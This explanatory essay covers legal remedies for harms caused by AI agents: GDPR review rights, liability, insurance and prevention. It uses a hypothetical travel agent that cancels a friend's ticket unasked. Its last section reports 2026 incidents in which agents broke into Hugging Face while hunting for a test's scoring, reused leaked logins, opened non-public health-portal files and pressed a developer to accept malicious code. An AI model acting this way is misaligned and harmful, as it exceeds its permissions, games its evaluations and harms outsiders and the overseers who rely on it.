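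In spring 2026 the ICO (2026) consulted on guidance about automated decisions, which it had to update because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In October it asked for evidence on agents specifically. Its director of technology regulation said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", and the ICO confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent incidents.

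Both authorities reject the defence that nobody in the company made the decision. That covers a company that uses an agent on its own customers, but it is less useful to Omar, who is not the travel company's customer and must first establish that the company is responsible to him.

### Where one decision ends and the next begins

The right to human review applies to a decision, but an agent takes a long series of steps. According to the National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026), the ICO's definition of an agent allows for "intermediate, self-defined objectives". Lena wanted a trip one week later, and reducing the party to three was an intermediate objective that neither she nor the travel company had set.

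Helbing defines a decision as a choice between alternatives that affects the outside world and concerns an individual case. Each of the agent's steps meets only part of this definition. Reading Omar's message as a refusal concerned him individually but changed nothing outside the software. Picking the cheaper option was a choice between alternatives, but it compared fees and did not concern his individual case. The cancellation affected the outside world, but the travel company could describe it as carrying out a choice already made. A company that examined the steps one by one might therefore conclude that none of them was a decision.

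In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice refused to let two companies split a loan refusal in this way. The ICO takes a similar approach to agents, according to the account of the October call for evidence in *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), from the legal directory Legal 500. Organisations have to assess the whole workflow, because several decisions can together have a significant effect on someone. Human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions does not necessarily amount to meaningful involvement. If the app had asked Lena, "Change flights for 240 euros?" and she had tapped yes, she would have taken part, but no human would have made a decision about Omar, because the question did not mention him.

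Looking at the whole workflow makes it easier to find a decision, but harder to say what that decision includes. Omar might want to contest the agent's reading of his message, the limit of 250 euros, or the company's rule that its agent may cancel tickets without asking. Only the agent's reading concerns him personally. If a reviewer at the travel company concluded that the agent had misread him, the company could apologise and buy him a ticket, but the rule would still apply to the next group of friends.

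An agent's memory can also carry a mistake into later tasks. The ICO reports concerns that inaccurate information stored there, whether the agent collected or invented it, will affect many later decisions. If this agent saved a note that Omar tends to drop out, it might leave him off the next booking too. He could use his right to have inaccurate data corrected, but he would first have to learn about the note, which a review of the Lisbon booking might not reveal.

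### When the user acts for purely personal purposes

Omar will complain to Lena first, but he has no rights against her under the GDPR because it exempts purely personal or household activities. Recital 18 describes these as having no connection with professional or commercial work, and its examples include private correspondence and keeping addresses. Planning a holiday with friends seems to fit easily. Even if Lena had deliberately removed Omar herself, she would not owe him a review.

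The Court of Justice reads the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003) it refused to apply the equivalent rule in the 1995 directive to a Swedish church volunteer who had published details about her colleagues on a public website. In *Ryneš* (2014) it refused to apply that rule to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath. A user whose agent published assessments of the neighbours would probably fall outside the exemption. Writing to an airline about a group of friends is much closer to ordinary private correspondence, even though the agent affects someone outside Lena's household.

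The exemption protects Lena but not the companies that supply her with the means of processing the data. Omar still has to show that one of them is a controller, because a processor would usually refer him to whoever gave the instructions. The travel company could argue that it only did what Lena asked. The AEPD supports a similar argument for businesses, treating the seller as a processor when an organisation buys an entire agent as a service. Applied to a private user, this reasoning leaves Omar with a processor and no controller, because the GDPR does not bind Lena, who gave the instructions.

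The ICO wants organisations to interpret "controller" broadly so that people have complete protection. Legal 500 reports that the ICO thinks decisions about an agent's permissions and access controls can show that a company is determining the means of processing. This broad view is more convincing in Omar's case, because although Lena chose the dates and a limit on fees, the travel company decided that its agent would read group chats and could cancel a ticket without asking. The argument would be weaker if a user changed these settings herself. If she ran an agent on her own laptop with a downloaded model, there might be no company that could be the controller.

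Neither regulator has settled the matter. The AEPD excludes agents in the domestic sphere from its guidance, but notes that legal obligations may arise there too. Writing for the ICO in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026) says these products raise "novel questions" about how the law applies, and announces guidance for spring 2027. He mentions that an agent may access a third party's information, for instance when it uses someone's contacts to send invitations. The ICO and the UK's competition authority advise users to think carefully before they give an agent information about other people, but this advice protects those people only if users follow it.

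The legal position is much simpler for business travel. The Spanish guidance describes an agent that finds a trip in an employee's calendar and books the transport and hotel. If the agent cancelled a colleague's ticket, the colleague could turn to the employer, which is clearly the controller. However, the employer would have paid for the ticket and could buy another, so the colleague would hardly need data protection law.

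### Agent actions that do trigger a review right

Companies also use agents in their dealings with people, and here the right to review works much as it does for the bank's credit software. The European Union's AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the rules that apply depend much more on the agent's field, its external actions and whose rights those actions affect than on its internal design.

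One paper sorts agents into nine categories and lists the laws that apply to each. A recruitment agent screens CVs, ranks candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejection emails. It falls under Article 22 of the GDPR and is a high-risk system under the AI Act. A rejected applicant can ask the employer for a review, just as she could if a recruiter had followed a chatbot's ranking.

Nannini and colleagues list customer service agents, which process refunds and change orders, only under the GDPR's general duties and the AI Act's transparency rules, unless the agent also contributes to credit or insurance decisions. This is probably right for a typical refund, but customers should be able to demand a human review of some refusals. Suppose an online shop's agent refuses to refund 900 euros for a broken laptop because the customer's past returns make her claim look fraudulent. The agent has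 evaluated her, no employee has looked at the claim, and losing 900 euros is serious for many households. She should be able to demand a review, and the shop can still pay her afterwards. If the same agent refused to refund 12 euros for a T-shirt, the effect would normally be too small. If it refused only because the deadline for returns had passed, the shop could also argue that the agent had merely checked a date.

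Housing is another likely case. The ICO describes an agent that uses incorrect information to assess a potential tenant's reliability for a lettings company. Today such a system may use only sources the company has approved, but a future agent could search vast numbers of data sets and draw its own inferences. A tenant it rejected would have a strong claim to a review. The reviewer might struggle to find the error, but the company could disregard the agent's assessment and check the tenant's references.

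Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. For Lena's agent, that list would include the other passengers on a booking. The travel company would at least have had to consider before launch what should happen to someone in Omar's position.

### What 63 public documents reveal

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined how much the public can learn about the controls around agents. They selected 63 documents released since 2020, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were material such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Each document had to describe a system that does more than answer with text and give enough detail about how the system's actions are controlled.

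One coder then went through the documents and recorded whether each function was clearly present, partly present, unclear, absent or not applicable. An agent that only tried again after an error did not count as having a means of recovery. A feedback form did not count as a clear way to contest an action unless the document also described how someone would review the complaint.

| Function | Clearly present | Partly present | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
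|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 |
| A pause before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| An independent check | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

Only one of the 63 documents gave a clear way to contest an action, and it came from general research on designing AI that people can challenge and did not describe a working agent. Although 30 documents clearly acknowledged that agents affect third parties, none clearly showed how someone in Omar's position could contest what a particular agent had done.

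These figures are weak evidence of how many companies offer such a route. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, so the sample is not representative. They also looked only at public material, and a company may well have a complaints process that it does not describe in its technical documentation. Most of the documents are research papers, where researchers have to explain what an agent can do but have little reason to mention a complaints desk. The 17 other documents showed the same pattern, but they are a small group.

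The contrast also depends on where a single coder drew the line between "clearly" and "partly". If both categories count, 55 documents describe the use of tools and 29 describe a way to contest, so the ratio falls from 40:1 to less than 2:1. The paper reports no check by a second coder, who might have drawn the line elsewhere. An automated search did find terms related to tools and records much more often than terms related to checks and appeals, but it cannot show whether a procedure would work.

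The large middle column is perhaps the more useful result. Many of the documents mention human review or correction without specifying when it happens or who can ask for it. Such a mention would not help Omar much, because he needs somewhere to send his complaint and someone who has to answer it.

### How many reviewers a thousand agents need

Suppose that a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which takes 200 actions a day that change something, such as a booking, a record or an order. People contest 1% of these actions, and each review takes 30 minutes. The daily load is

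1,000 × 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 hours = 1,000 hours.

At eight hours a day, that would take 125 full-time reviewers. The inputs are all invented, but the calculation shows that a small share of complaints can require a large department.

Whether this is too much depends on how much work the agents save. If an employee would need three minutes for each action, the 200,000 actions would take 10,000 hours a day, so reviews would use up a tenth of the time saved. That is a considerable amount of time, but it doesn't make human review impossible. The Austrian authority did not require the energy supplier to check every application by hand, but it expected reviews when customers asked. Article 22 contains no exception for companies that receive too many requests.

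The review load also depends on the unit of review. If the agents' actions come in runs of 20, the company has 10,000 runs a day. If people contest 1% of the runs and each review takes two hours because the reviewer has to follow the whole run, the load falls to 200 hours a day. The ICO's view that organisations should assess entire workflows may therefore mean fewer but longer reviews.

The share of people who complain is the least certain number. Someone who does not know that an agent acted will not ask for a review, so a company that informs nobody might have almost no reviews to do. Few complaints would then be poor evidence that its agents make few mistakes.

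### Identifiers, notice and confirmation

Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each action an identifier that links it to the original request, the permission, the rule applied and the organisation responsible. Omar could quote the identifier in his complaint without having to obtain Lena's messages. Developers would see the full record, while Omar would see only the action that concerned him, its claimed basis and how to have it corrected.

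The identifier has to be passed on with the action, which is hard when several companies are involved. If the agent logs in to the airline's website with Lena's password, the airline sees only Lena, and the identifier stays in the travel company's records. The airline would need a way to recognise agents and store their identifiers. The ICO also wants a clear way to tell when an agent is operating, and according to Legal 500 it suggests that deployers register each agent to an owner, with a fixed purpose and set permissions. Better records can reduce privacy by exposing the private messages and work of many people who will never complain, and they do not oblige anyone to review the action.

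Notifying third parties would solve a more basic problem, since Omar did not know he had anything to contest. The ICO warns of "invisible processing", in which people cannot use their rights because they are unaware that an organisation is using their data. UK law already requires organisations that get personal data from someone other than the person it describes to inform that person within a reasonable period. That period may be far too long when a flight has been cancelled.

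A sensible rule would require notifying people when someone else's AI agent changes something they own or rely on, such as a ticket, an appointment or an account. Notifying them of every action would be useless, because they would stop reading the messages. Each message should state what changed and where to complain, without revealing the user's private reasons.

In Omar's case, the airline could send the notice. Airlines know who is on each booking, and if they have contact details for every passenger, they can email anyone whose ticket somebody else cancels. This would be cheaper than a new identifier system. It would also help in a case where Lena cancelled the ticket herself by mistake, and nobody would need to establish whether an agent was involved. It works less well when nobody keeps a list of the people affected. If an agent cancels a restaurant table for eight, the restaurant probably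 has only one name.

The third repair is to have the agent ask the user before it takes an action that is hard to reverse. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that the agent pause before a purchase, cancellation or refund and show the exact itinerary, the final price and the travellers affected. They consider "shall I proceed?" too vague. They also warn against asking too often, since people get used to confirming everything. The harder an action is to undo, the more evidence the agent should present first. The ICO already describes agents that need permission for purchases above a set amount, and it accepts that such prompts may make a product less convenient.

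Confirmation would probably have prevented more harm here than either of the other repairs. If the app had told Lena it was about to cancel Omar's ticket without a refund, she would almost certainly have stopped it. But confirmation can also weaken the right to review. If Lena reads the warning and confirms anyway, a human with real power has made the decision, so the decision is no longer solely automated. Omar then cannot claim a review from the travel company under Article 22, and the household exemption prevents him from claiming one from Lena.

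Asking Omar as well would be better. The agent could message him before cancelling his ticket, or the airline could require his consent. Fares may rise while the agent waits for an answer, and one friend who never replies could hold up the other three. The agent could set a deadline and leave Omar's ticket untouched if he does not respond. Lena would then know that she had to choose between paying 320 euros to move everyone and keeping the original dates.

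## Irreversible harm and remedies that come afterwards

If Omar notices a few days before the flight that his ticket is gone, the travel company can buy him another. If he notices that morning and the plane is full, it can only pay him for the ticket and perhaps for the lost holiday. If the agent had asked him before cancelling, he would have needed neither a new ticket nor compensation. The law has a separate tool for each situation. A review changes an outcome, compensation pays for a harm, and a preventive rule or order keeps the harm from happening.

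The three remedies do different things. The difference matters little for a cheap flight, but when a harm is permanent, or larger than anyone can pay for, review and compensation may both be useless.

### What each tool needs

EU data protection law contains all three, and the credit-score cases include an example of each. The agency KSV1870 did a recheck by hand, the Bremen court awarded damages, and the Austrian authority banned scoring the energy customer for automated decisions without his consent.

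| | Review | Compensation | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it starts | After a decision | After a harm | Before a harm |
| What it needs | A decision about a person, and an organisation that can still decide differently | A victim, proof of the cause, and a loss that money can make good | Someone who sees the danger in time and has the power to stop it |
| Who pays | The organisation, by granting what it should have granted | Whoever is liable, or their insurer; otherwise the victim | The company that takes the precaution, even if nothing would have gone wrong |
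| How a catastrophe defeats it | It may involve no decision about anyone, and nobody can undo it | Nobody has enough money, or no sum would be enough | Nobody foresaw it, or the company was out of reach |

Harms differ in how far a later review can undo them. A benefits office can withdraw a wrongful refusal after four months and pay the arrears, but much of the damage will remain if the claimant has lost her flat in the meantime. A company that has let the public download a model cannot take back the copies, and if someone uses one to help make a biological weapon, no later decision by the company will get rid of the weapon.

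Compensation copes better with permanent loss, because money can replace sunken cargo. The prospect of paying also makes people more careful beforehand. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, since a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. They conclude that voluntary safety standards for AI may already have some legal force, because a court can hold a company to reasonable practice even where the whole industry does less. But the tugboat's owner learned what the standard was only after the cargo was lost.

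Courts and regulators can issue preventive orders before any loss occurs. However, an individual who asks a court for one usually has to show that the danger threatens her in particular, which the hospital administrator could hardly do. A regulator can act without a victim, but it has to understand the danger and have authority over the company.

### Shavell's four conditions

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is still the standard account of when society should rely on liability, the threat of having to pay for harm, and when it should set safety rules. It compares the two on four points: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the activity, whether the parties could pay in full for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

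The best argument for leaving frontier AI to liability is that companies know their models far better than officials do, and a detailed rule could ban something harmless while missing what is dangerous. But this advantage is smaller than in a mature industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the science of evaluating and controlling advanced models as very young, and cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. A company that has not looked for a danger knows no more about it than the regulator does. Rules can also make use of what companies know, for example by requiring them to run tests and report the results without telling them how to build the model.

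Liability is a weaker remedy when those responsible for harm can escape a lawsuit. The late-diagnosed patients could not show that the chatbot had harmed them, and national borders add another obstacle. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives false advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. After a deliberate attack, the victims may never identify the attacker, and the developer will blame the attacker for the harm. Kierans and colleagues propose closing this gap with a rule from nuclear energy, which makes an operator liable for what intruders do if it failed to secure the plant.

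Liability costs less to run than regulation. Shavell (2012) points out that a court examines whether someone was careless only if harm has occurred, whereas a regulator checks everyone all the time. Courts can therefore examine each case more closely. This matters for the millions of companies that use AI in ordinary ways, but much less for frontier models, because only a handful of companies build them and a regulator could inspect them all. The saving also depends on waiting until something has gone wrong, which is a poor way to save money if the first accident could be a disaster.

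Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. In his earlier *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), he found that it generally makes sense to use both regulation and liability, because regulators know too little and some parties cannot pay for the harm they cause or are never sued. He was not writing about AI, and frontier AI might differ most from the factories and chemicals of the 1980s in the size of the possible harm compared with the money available to pay for it.

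### A precaution that the company would skip

Economists and lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot fully pay what a court orders it to pay. Its victims may go without full compensation, and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a party will also take less care, because it cannot lose more than it has.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI company has a 1 in 1,000 chance this year of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion. The company has $20 billion, including any insurance, and could halve the risk by spending $100 million.

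| | Society | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $500 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss without the precaution (1 in 1,000) | $500 million | $20 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution (1 in 2,000) | $250 million | $10 million |
| Saving | $250 million | $10 million |
| Saving minus the cost of the precaution | $150 million | −$90 million |

Society would gain from the precaution, but the company would lose $90 million by taking it. A careful manager who considered only the company's money would reject it, even though in this example the courts work perfectly and the victims are certain to win.

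In general, if *H* is the harm, *F* the company's funds, *c* the cost of the precaution and *d* the reduction in the probability of disaster, the company gains from the precaution only if

*d* × min(*H*, *F*) > *c*.

Here *d* is 0.0005, so the company would need more than $200 billion for the precaution to pay for itself. If the disaster were twice as bad, the precaution would be twice as valuable to society but no more valuable to the company.

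The shortfall also affects whether a company takes on a risky activity at all. In a model of individuals, Shavell (2005) found that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause take part in the dangerous activity too often. He thought that many of his conclusions would also hold for companies. An AI developer in this position might release a model that it should have withheld.

### Kolt on rare disasters

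The legal scholar Noam Kolt reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2023). A black swan is a rare event with enormous consequences that people tend to overlook until it happens. Kolt argues that companies building AI have little reason to install adequate safeguards against harms that fall on society rather than on them. He thinks legislators have concentrated on immediate problems such as biased lending. He cites the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence of the damage that neglecting unlikely disasters can do, and calls for "algorithmic preparedness", meaning rules that anticipate such events, as governments try to do in public health and finance.

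Kolt's argument would hold even if every frontier company could pay $500 billion. If AI systems gradually damaged a country's political institutions, a developer with ample funds might still never have to pay for the harm.

Experience is also a poor guide to risk when disasters are rare. A company with a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster. A company with ten times that risk, 1 in 100, still has a 90% chance. Ten years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence of which company is safer, and a manager who has had them will naturally think the precautions excessive.

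Trout argues that companies neglect protection against disasters for commercial reasons. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so companies work hard on that problem and expect to win business by solving it. Protection against a disaster that may never happen attracts few customers, and spending on it leaves less money for the race to release the next model. His evidence includes a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey measures researchers' views of the field as a whole, so it is weaker evidence of how any one company spends its budget.

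Kolt's complaint about legislators is partly out of date, because the final AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk.

### Whether frontier companies could pay

Trout tested whether frontier AI companies could pay a $20 billion liability. He chose this sum because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and were very unlikely to have trouble paying.

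He thought many start-ups would go bankrupt. Mistral had annual revenue of about $30 million and Cohere about $100 million. Such companies mostly own software, reputation and know-how, which are hard for creditors to sell, and their employees can leave for a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI might have been able to raise the money, unless the disaster frightened their investors into selling. xAI looked safer because it had Elon Musk's fortune behind it and perhaps owned many expensive chips.

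These figures date from mid-2025, and the two largest start-ups have grown a great deal since. Trout put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion, but Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that it had passed $65 billion. In September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*). Both reports are second-hand, but if they are roughly right, either company could probably survive a $20 billion claim today, though smaller developers probably could not.

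However, $20 billion is small compared with the disasters considered in this debate. A $500 billion claim would exceed the funds of nearly every company that builds frontier models, and would equal about 45% of the $1.1 trillion that all American property and casualty insurers hold in reserve for unexpected losses.

Trout also doubts that a lack of money is the main problem, because in the simple model a company considers only its current assets and ignores the future profits its owners would lose in a bankruptcy. If investors value a company at $300 billion, as they did OpenAI in March 2025, and a disaster would wipe out that value, halving the risk is worth $150 million to them, more than the $100 million precaution costs.

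But he does not think companies calculate this way. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. They believe they are in a race that could decide the future of humanity, and falling behind is a more pressing danger for them than an unlikely lawsuit. The argument is a thought experiment about two people, so it proves little, though it is hard to dismiss. If it is right, liability works poorly even against companies that can pay.

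### Mandatory insurance

The usual remedy for defendants who cannot pay damages is compulsory insurance, as with drivers in most countries. Insurance could also reduce accidents, because an insurer that expects to pay for them has reasons to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more, refuse to cover some activities and fund safety research. Trout calls this a regulatory effect. Insurance reduces accidents overall only if this effect outweighs moral hazard, the tendency of people to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

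Ordinary insurance already covers most of the small accidents that AI has caused, although more insurers are beginning to exclude AI. Catastrophes are less likely to be covered. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit the payment for each event. Under a policy with a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer pays no more than $5 million for a data breach, even if it leads to 50 lawsuits.

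Trout therefore proposes an insurance mandate for catastrophic risk only. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together, would cover the few major companies. Developers could not satisfy the mandate through their own insurance subsidiaries. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks. He states that it did not fund the research, and his argument for a monopoly insurer owned by its customers does not obviously serve his employer's interests.

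The insurer's calculation is the same as the company's, though. If it has promised to pay at most $20 billion, halving a 1 in 1,000 risk saves it $10 million on average, so it has no financial reason to insist on a precaution costing $100 million. That changes if the precaution also prevents smaller accidents. If it halved a 1 in 50 chance of a $20 billion accident, it would save the insurer $200 million on average. The insurer would then demand the precaution, which would also protect the public against the larger disaster. Trout relies on a link of this kind when he argues that work against insurable catastrophes should also reduce the uninsurable ones. The link is plausible for a badly secured model, but less so for a danger that appears only in much more capable systems.

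He accepts that nobody can commercially insure against human extinction. In other work he has suggested that the government could charge developers a premium for disasters that no insurer will cover and spend the money on safety. He acknowledges that this premium would in effect be a tax. It could give companies the right incentive if someone could estimate the risk, but it would not be a remedy that comes after the harm.

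Mandatory insurance can therefore keep liability workable for serious accidents whose damages an insurer can pay. It might also slightly strengthen the right to human review against deployers. A bank's insurer could require prompt human review of refused loans if that reduced discrimination claims. An insurer would have no similar reason to ask a model provider to review a disaster.

### Weil's case for punitive damages

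In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that no court will collect damages after the worst disasters. He therefore proposes that courts collect earlier, by adding punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that reveals the risk of a much larger one. Those damages would reflect the larger risk.

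An AI agent buying electricity for a company could manipulate the regional market to meet its savings target and leave one town without power for an evening. If the damage were $10 million but the same fault could have shut down a national grid, ordinary compensation would make the developer pay for the damage to the town. Weil would also make it pay for the risk to the grid.

His proposal works well with the figures above. The company could never pay $480 billion of the $500 billion disaster. At odds of 1 in 1,000 a year, that is an expected loss of $480 million a year that the company would not bear. If smaller accidents with the same cause happen once in ten years, a court could add $4.8 billion to the damages in each one. The precaution halves both risks, so it saves the company $240 million a year in expected punitive damages, plus the original $10 million. The total of $250 million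 equals the benefit to society, and the company would now take the precaution.

But this method depends on frequent warnings. If the smaller accidents happened once every 100 years, the court would have to add $48 billion to each, more than the company's $20 billion. With those funds, the method works only if such accidents happen at least about once every 42 years, and it fails completely for a danger that gives no warning.

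The court would also have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened. If it put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000, the extra damages would fall from $4.8 billion to $48 million. Experts' estimates of the risks of AI differ by more than this factor of 100.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. In the electricity example, they would be 480 times the compensation. German courts do not award punitive damages. Weil knows existing doctrine would have to change. He would make punitive damages available without malice or recklessness, and would consider treating the training and use of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so that victims need not prove carelessness. He also favours compulsory insurance. According to Trout,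 Weil would like it to pay only after the company has exhausted its own assets, so that the owners still have something to lose.

Of the replies in this debate, this one comes closest to making liability work for a disaster that the company could never pay for. It would not compensate the victims of that disaster, since the money would have gone to the people in the small town or to the state. It also does not create a right to human review, because the agent in the example never decided anything about a resident of the town.

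### Harms that nobody predicted

Tran argues for remedies after the event because regulators cannot foresee every harm. AI systems can behave in ways that appear only in real-world use, and their behaviour depends on changing data and circumstances. The number of possible harms and their probabilities are unknown. She concludes that even a sophisticated list of risks will miss some, so the law needs ways to decide who is responsible and to compensate people afterwards.

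Much of this is convincing. When a chatbot invented a murder conviction for a Norwegian father, he needed a way to complain, and nobody would have written a rule against such an invention in advance. The EU has strengthened liability somewhat. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to new products from December 2026, expressly covers software and makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. But the European Commission dropped a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

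Unpredictability is also a problem for liability. A company cannot take a specific precaution against a harm it cannot imagine, and an insurer cannot easily price it. Strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, at least gives the company a reason to search for unknown dangers. But this incentive is limited in the same way as before, because the company can lose no more than it has.

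Some preventive measures also work without an accurate prediction of the harm. An engineer can fit an emergency stop without knowing which accident will require it. Testing a model with a few thousand users before giving it to millions limits the damage from problems nobody foresaw. Tran herself mentions regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under supervision to find unexpected risks. Sandboxes are also a form of prevention, but they depend much less on foresight than a list of prohibited uses does.

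For large accidents, Tran considers funds that pay victims without a long argument about fault, like those countries have set up for people injured by vaccines. Another model is the 1957 American law that limited the nuclear industry's liability to the insurance it could obtain, so that victims would be paid quickly. Kierans and colleagues point out that an accident could cost far more than this limit. Tran also asks why taxpayers should support a fund for AI, whose public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines and electricity.

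Her argument is strongest for harms of moderate size. She concedes that a catastrophe would cause more harm than any single state could remedy, and the funds she describes would then run out, as other funds would.

### A human right to prevention

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international human rights law already requires governments to act before the harm occurs. Under the right to life, a state must not only refrain from killing people but also take active steps to protect them from threats, including threats from private companies.

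Because nobody has shown how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, they rely on the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and applies to the right to life. They conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, because experts generally agree that this risk is above zero.

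Only this reply treats prevention as something governments owe to people, rather than just sensible policy. It also answers Kolt's worry that nobody has a reason to deal with rare disasters. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the exact content of the precautionary principle. A risk above zero is also a very low threshold. If the chance of the $500 billion disaster were 1 in 100 million, halving it would be worth $2,500. They could reply that no sum is high enough to reflect the value of preventing human extinction. Even then, a government couldn't tell from the principle whether to require tests, limit the size of models or stop their development.

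A court would probably want firmer evidence. In Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court relied on the right to life when it upheld an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, but it could draw on decades of climate research and targets that governments had broadly accepted. The main evidence for extinction by AI is the opinion of experts, who disagree with each other. Enforcement would also be hard in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The country has ratified the main treaty protecting the right to life, but declared that its courts cannot apply the treaty directly.

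A successful claim would oblige the state to make rules, which could protect people who will never know that they were in danger. It would not give the hospital administrator a right to human review, because the state's failure to regulate is not an automated decision about a person. If the new rules required companies to get official approval before releasing a frontier model, there would be a decision to contest, but it would be a civil servant's decision about a model. Whether the administrator could challenge it would depend on who has standing to take the regulator to court.

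## Four incidents of 2026 and who could have asked for review

The $500 billion disaster is an invented example, but in 2026 AI agents did interfere with the systems and work of outsiders. This section examines whether anyone could have asked for a review in four of these incidents. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Around the same time, agents in a British government test pressed a software developer to accept malicious code.

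All four incidents were security failures during training or testing, when the organisations had left out some of the safeguards that protect ordinary users. They are weak evidence about other dangers of frontier AI, such as help with building weapons or a slightly misleading health chatbot, but they show how well a right to review works when a machine acts against outsiders and no employee approves its steps.

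Omar, whose ticket an AI agent cancelled, struggled to find a company that had to answer him. In these four cases, no private user had given the instructions, so outsiders could tell whom to ask once the organisation came forward. But hardly anyone in these cases could point to a decision about themselves, as Omar could.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for researchers and companies. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents were taking a hacking test when they began looking on the platform for material about the test. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. They seemed to want clues about how the test was scored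 more than the answers themselves.

The main victim, Hugging Face, was a company, and Article 22 of the GDPR protects only people. Some of its users were also affected. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the company's later findings that the agents opened five customer datasets, which seemed to contain hacking exercises and solutions, and that the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. OpenAI reports that one agent also found 14 sets of users' login details on the internet and passed them on to other agents.

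That agent checked whether each account had permission to change content on the platform. This choice has consequences for real people, but it resembles Helbing's door lock, which matches a fingerprint without evaluating the person. The agents came closer to deciding something about a person when one of them proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it asked the others to agree or object, and a reply rejected the idea. An email would hardly have had a significant effect on the owner anyway.

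Hugging Face detected the attack itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but it did not yet know which model the system used. It promised to contact affected parties as required. On 20 July, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

Users of other services may have been slower to find out. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to disclose that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. It said it was notifying the owners of the services. The account holders would find out only if those companies told them.

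A user in the EU would have some data protection rights if the search records identified her. Hugging Face would have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put users at risk. It would have to tell her directly if the risk was high. She could ask Hugging Face for a copy of her data, and perhaps OpenAI too if its agents had collected her login details. But neither company would have a decision to reconsider. Hugging Face had already replaced the stolen credentials, and human review could not undo the copying of a dataset.

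### The Medicare statistics portal

One question in the Australian case is whether the agent saw anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent opened non-public files on a portal with statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme.

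The agent does not seem to have accessed individual records. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and obtained a list of files. Its review found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, stressed that the portal held aggregated statistics and not patient records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

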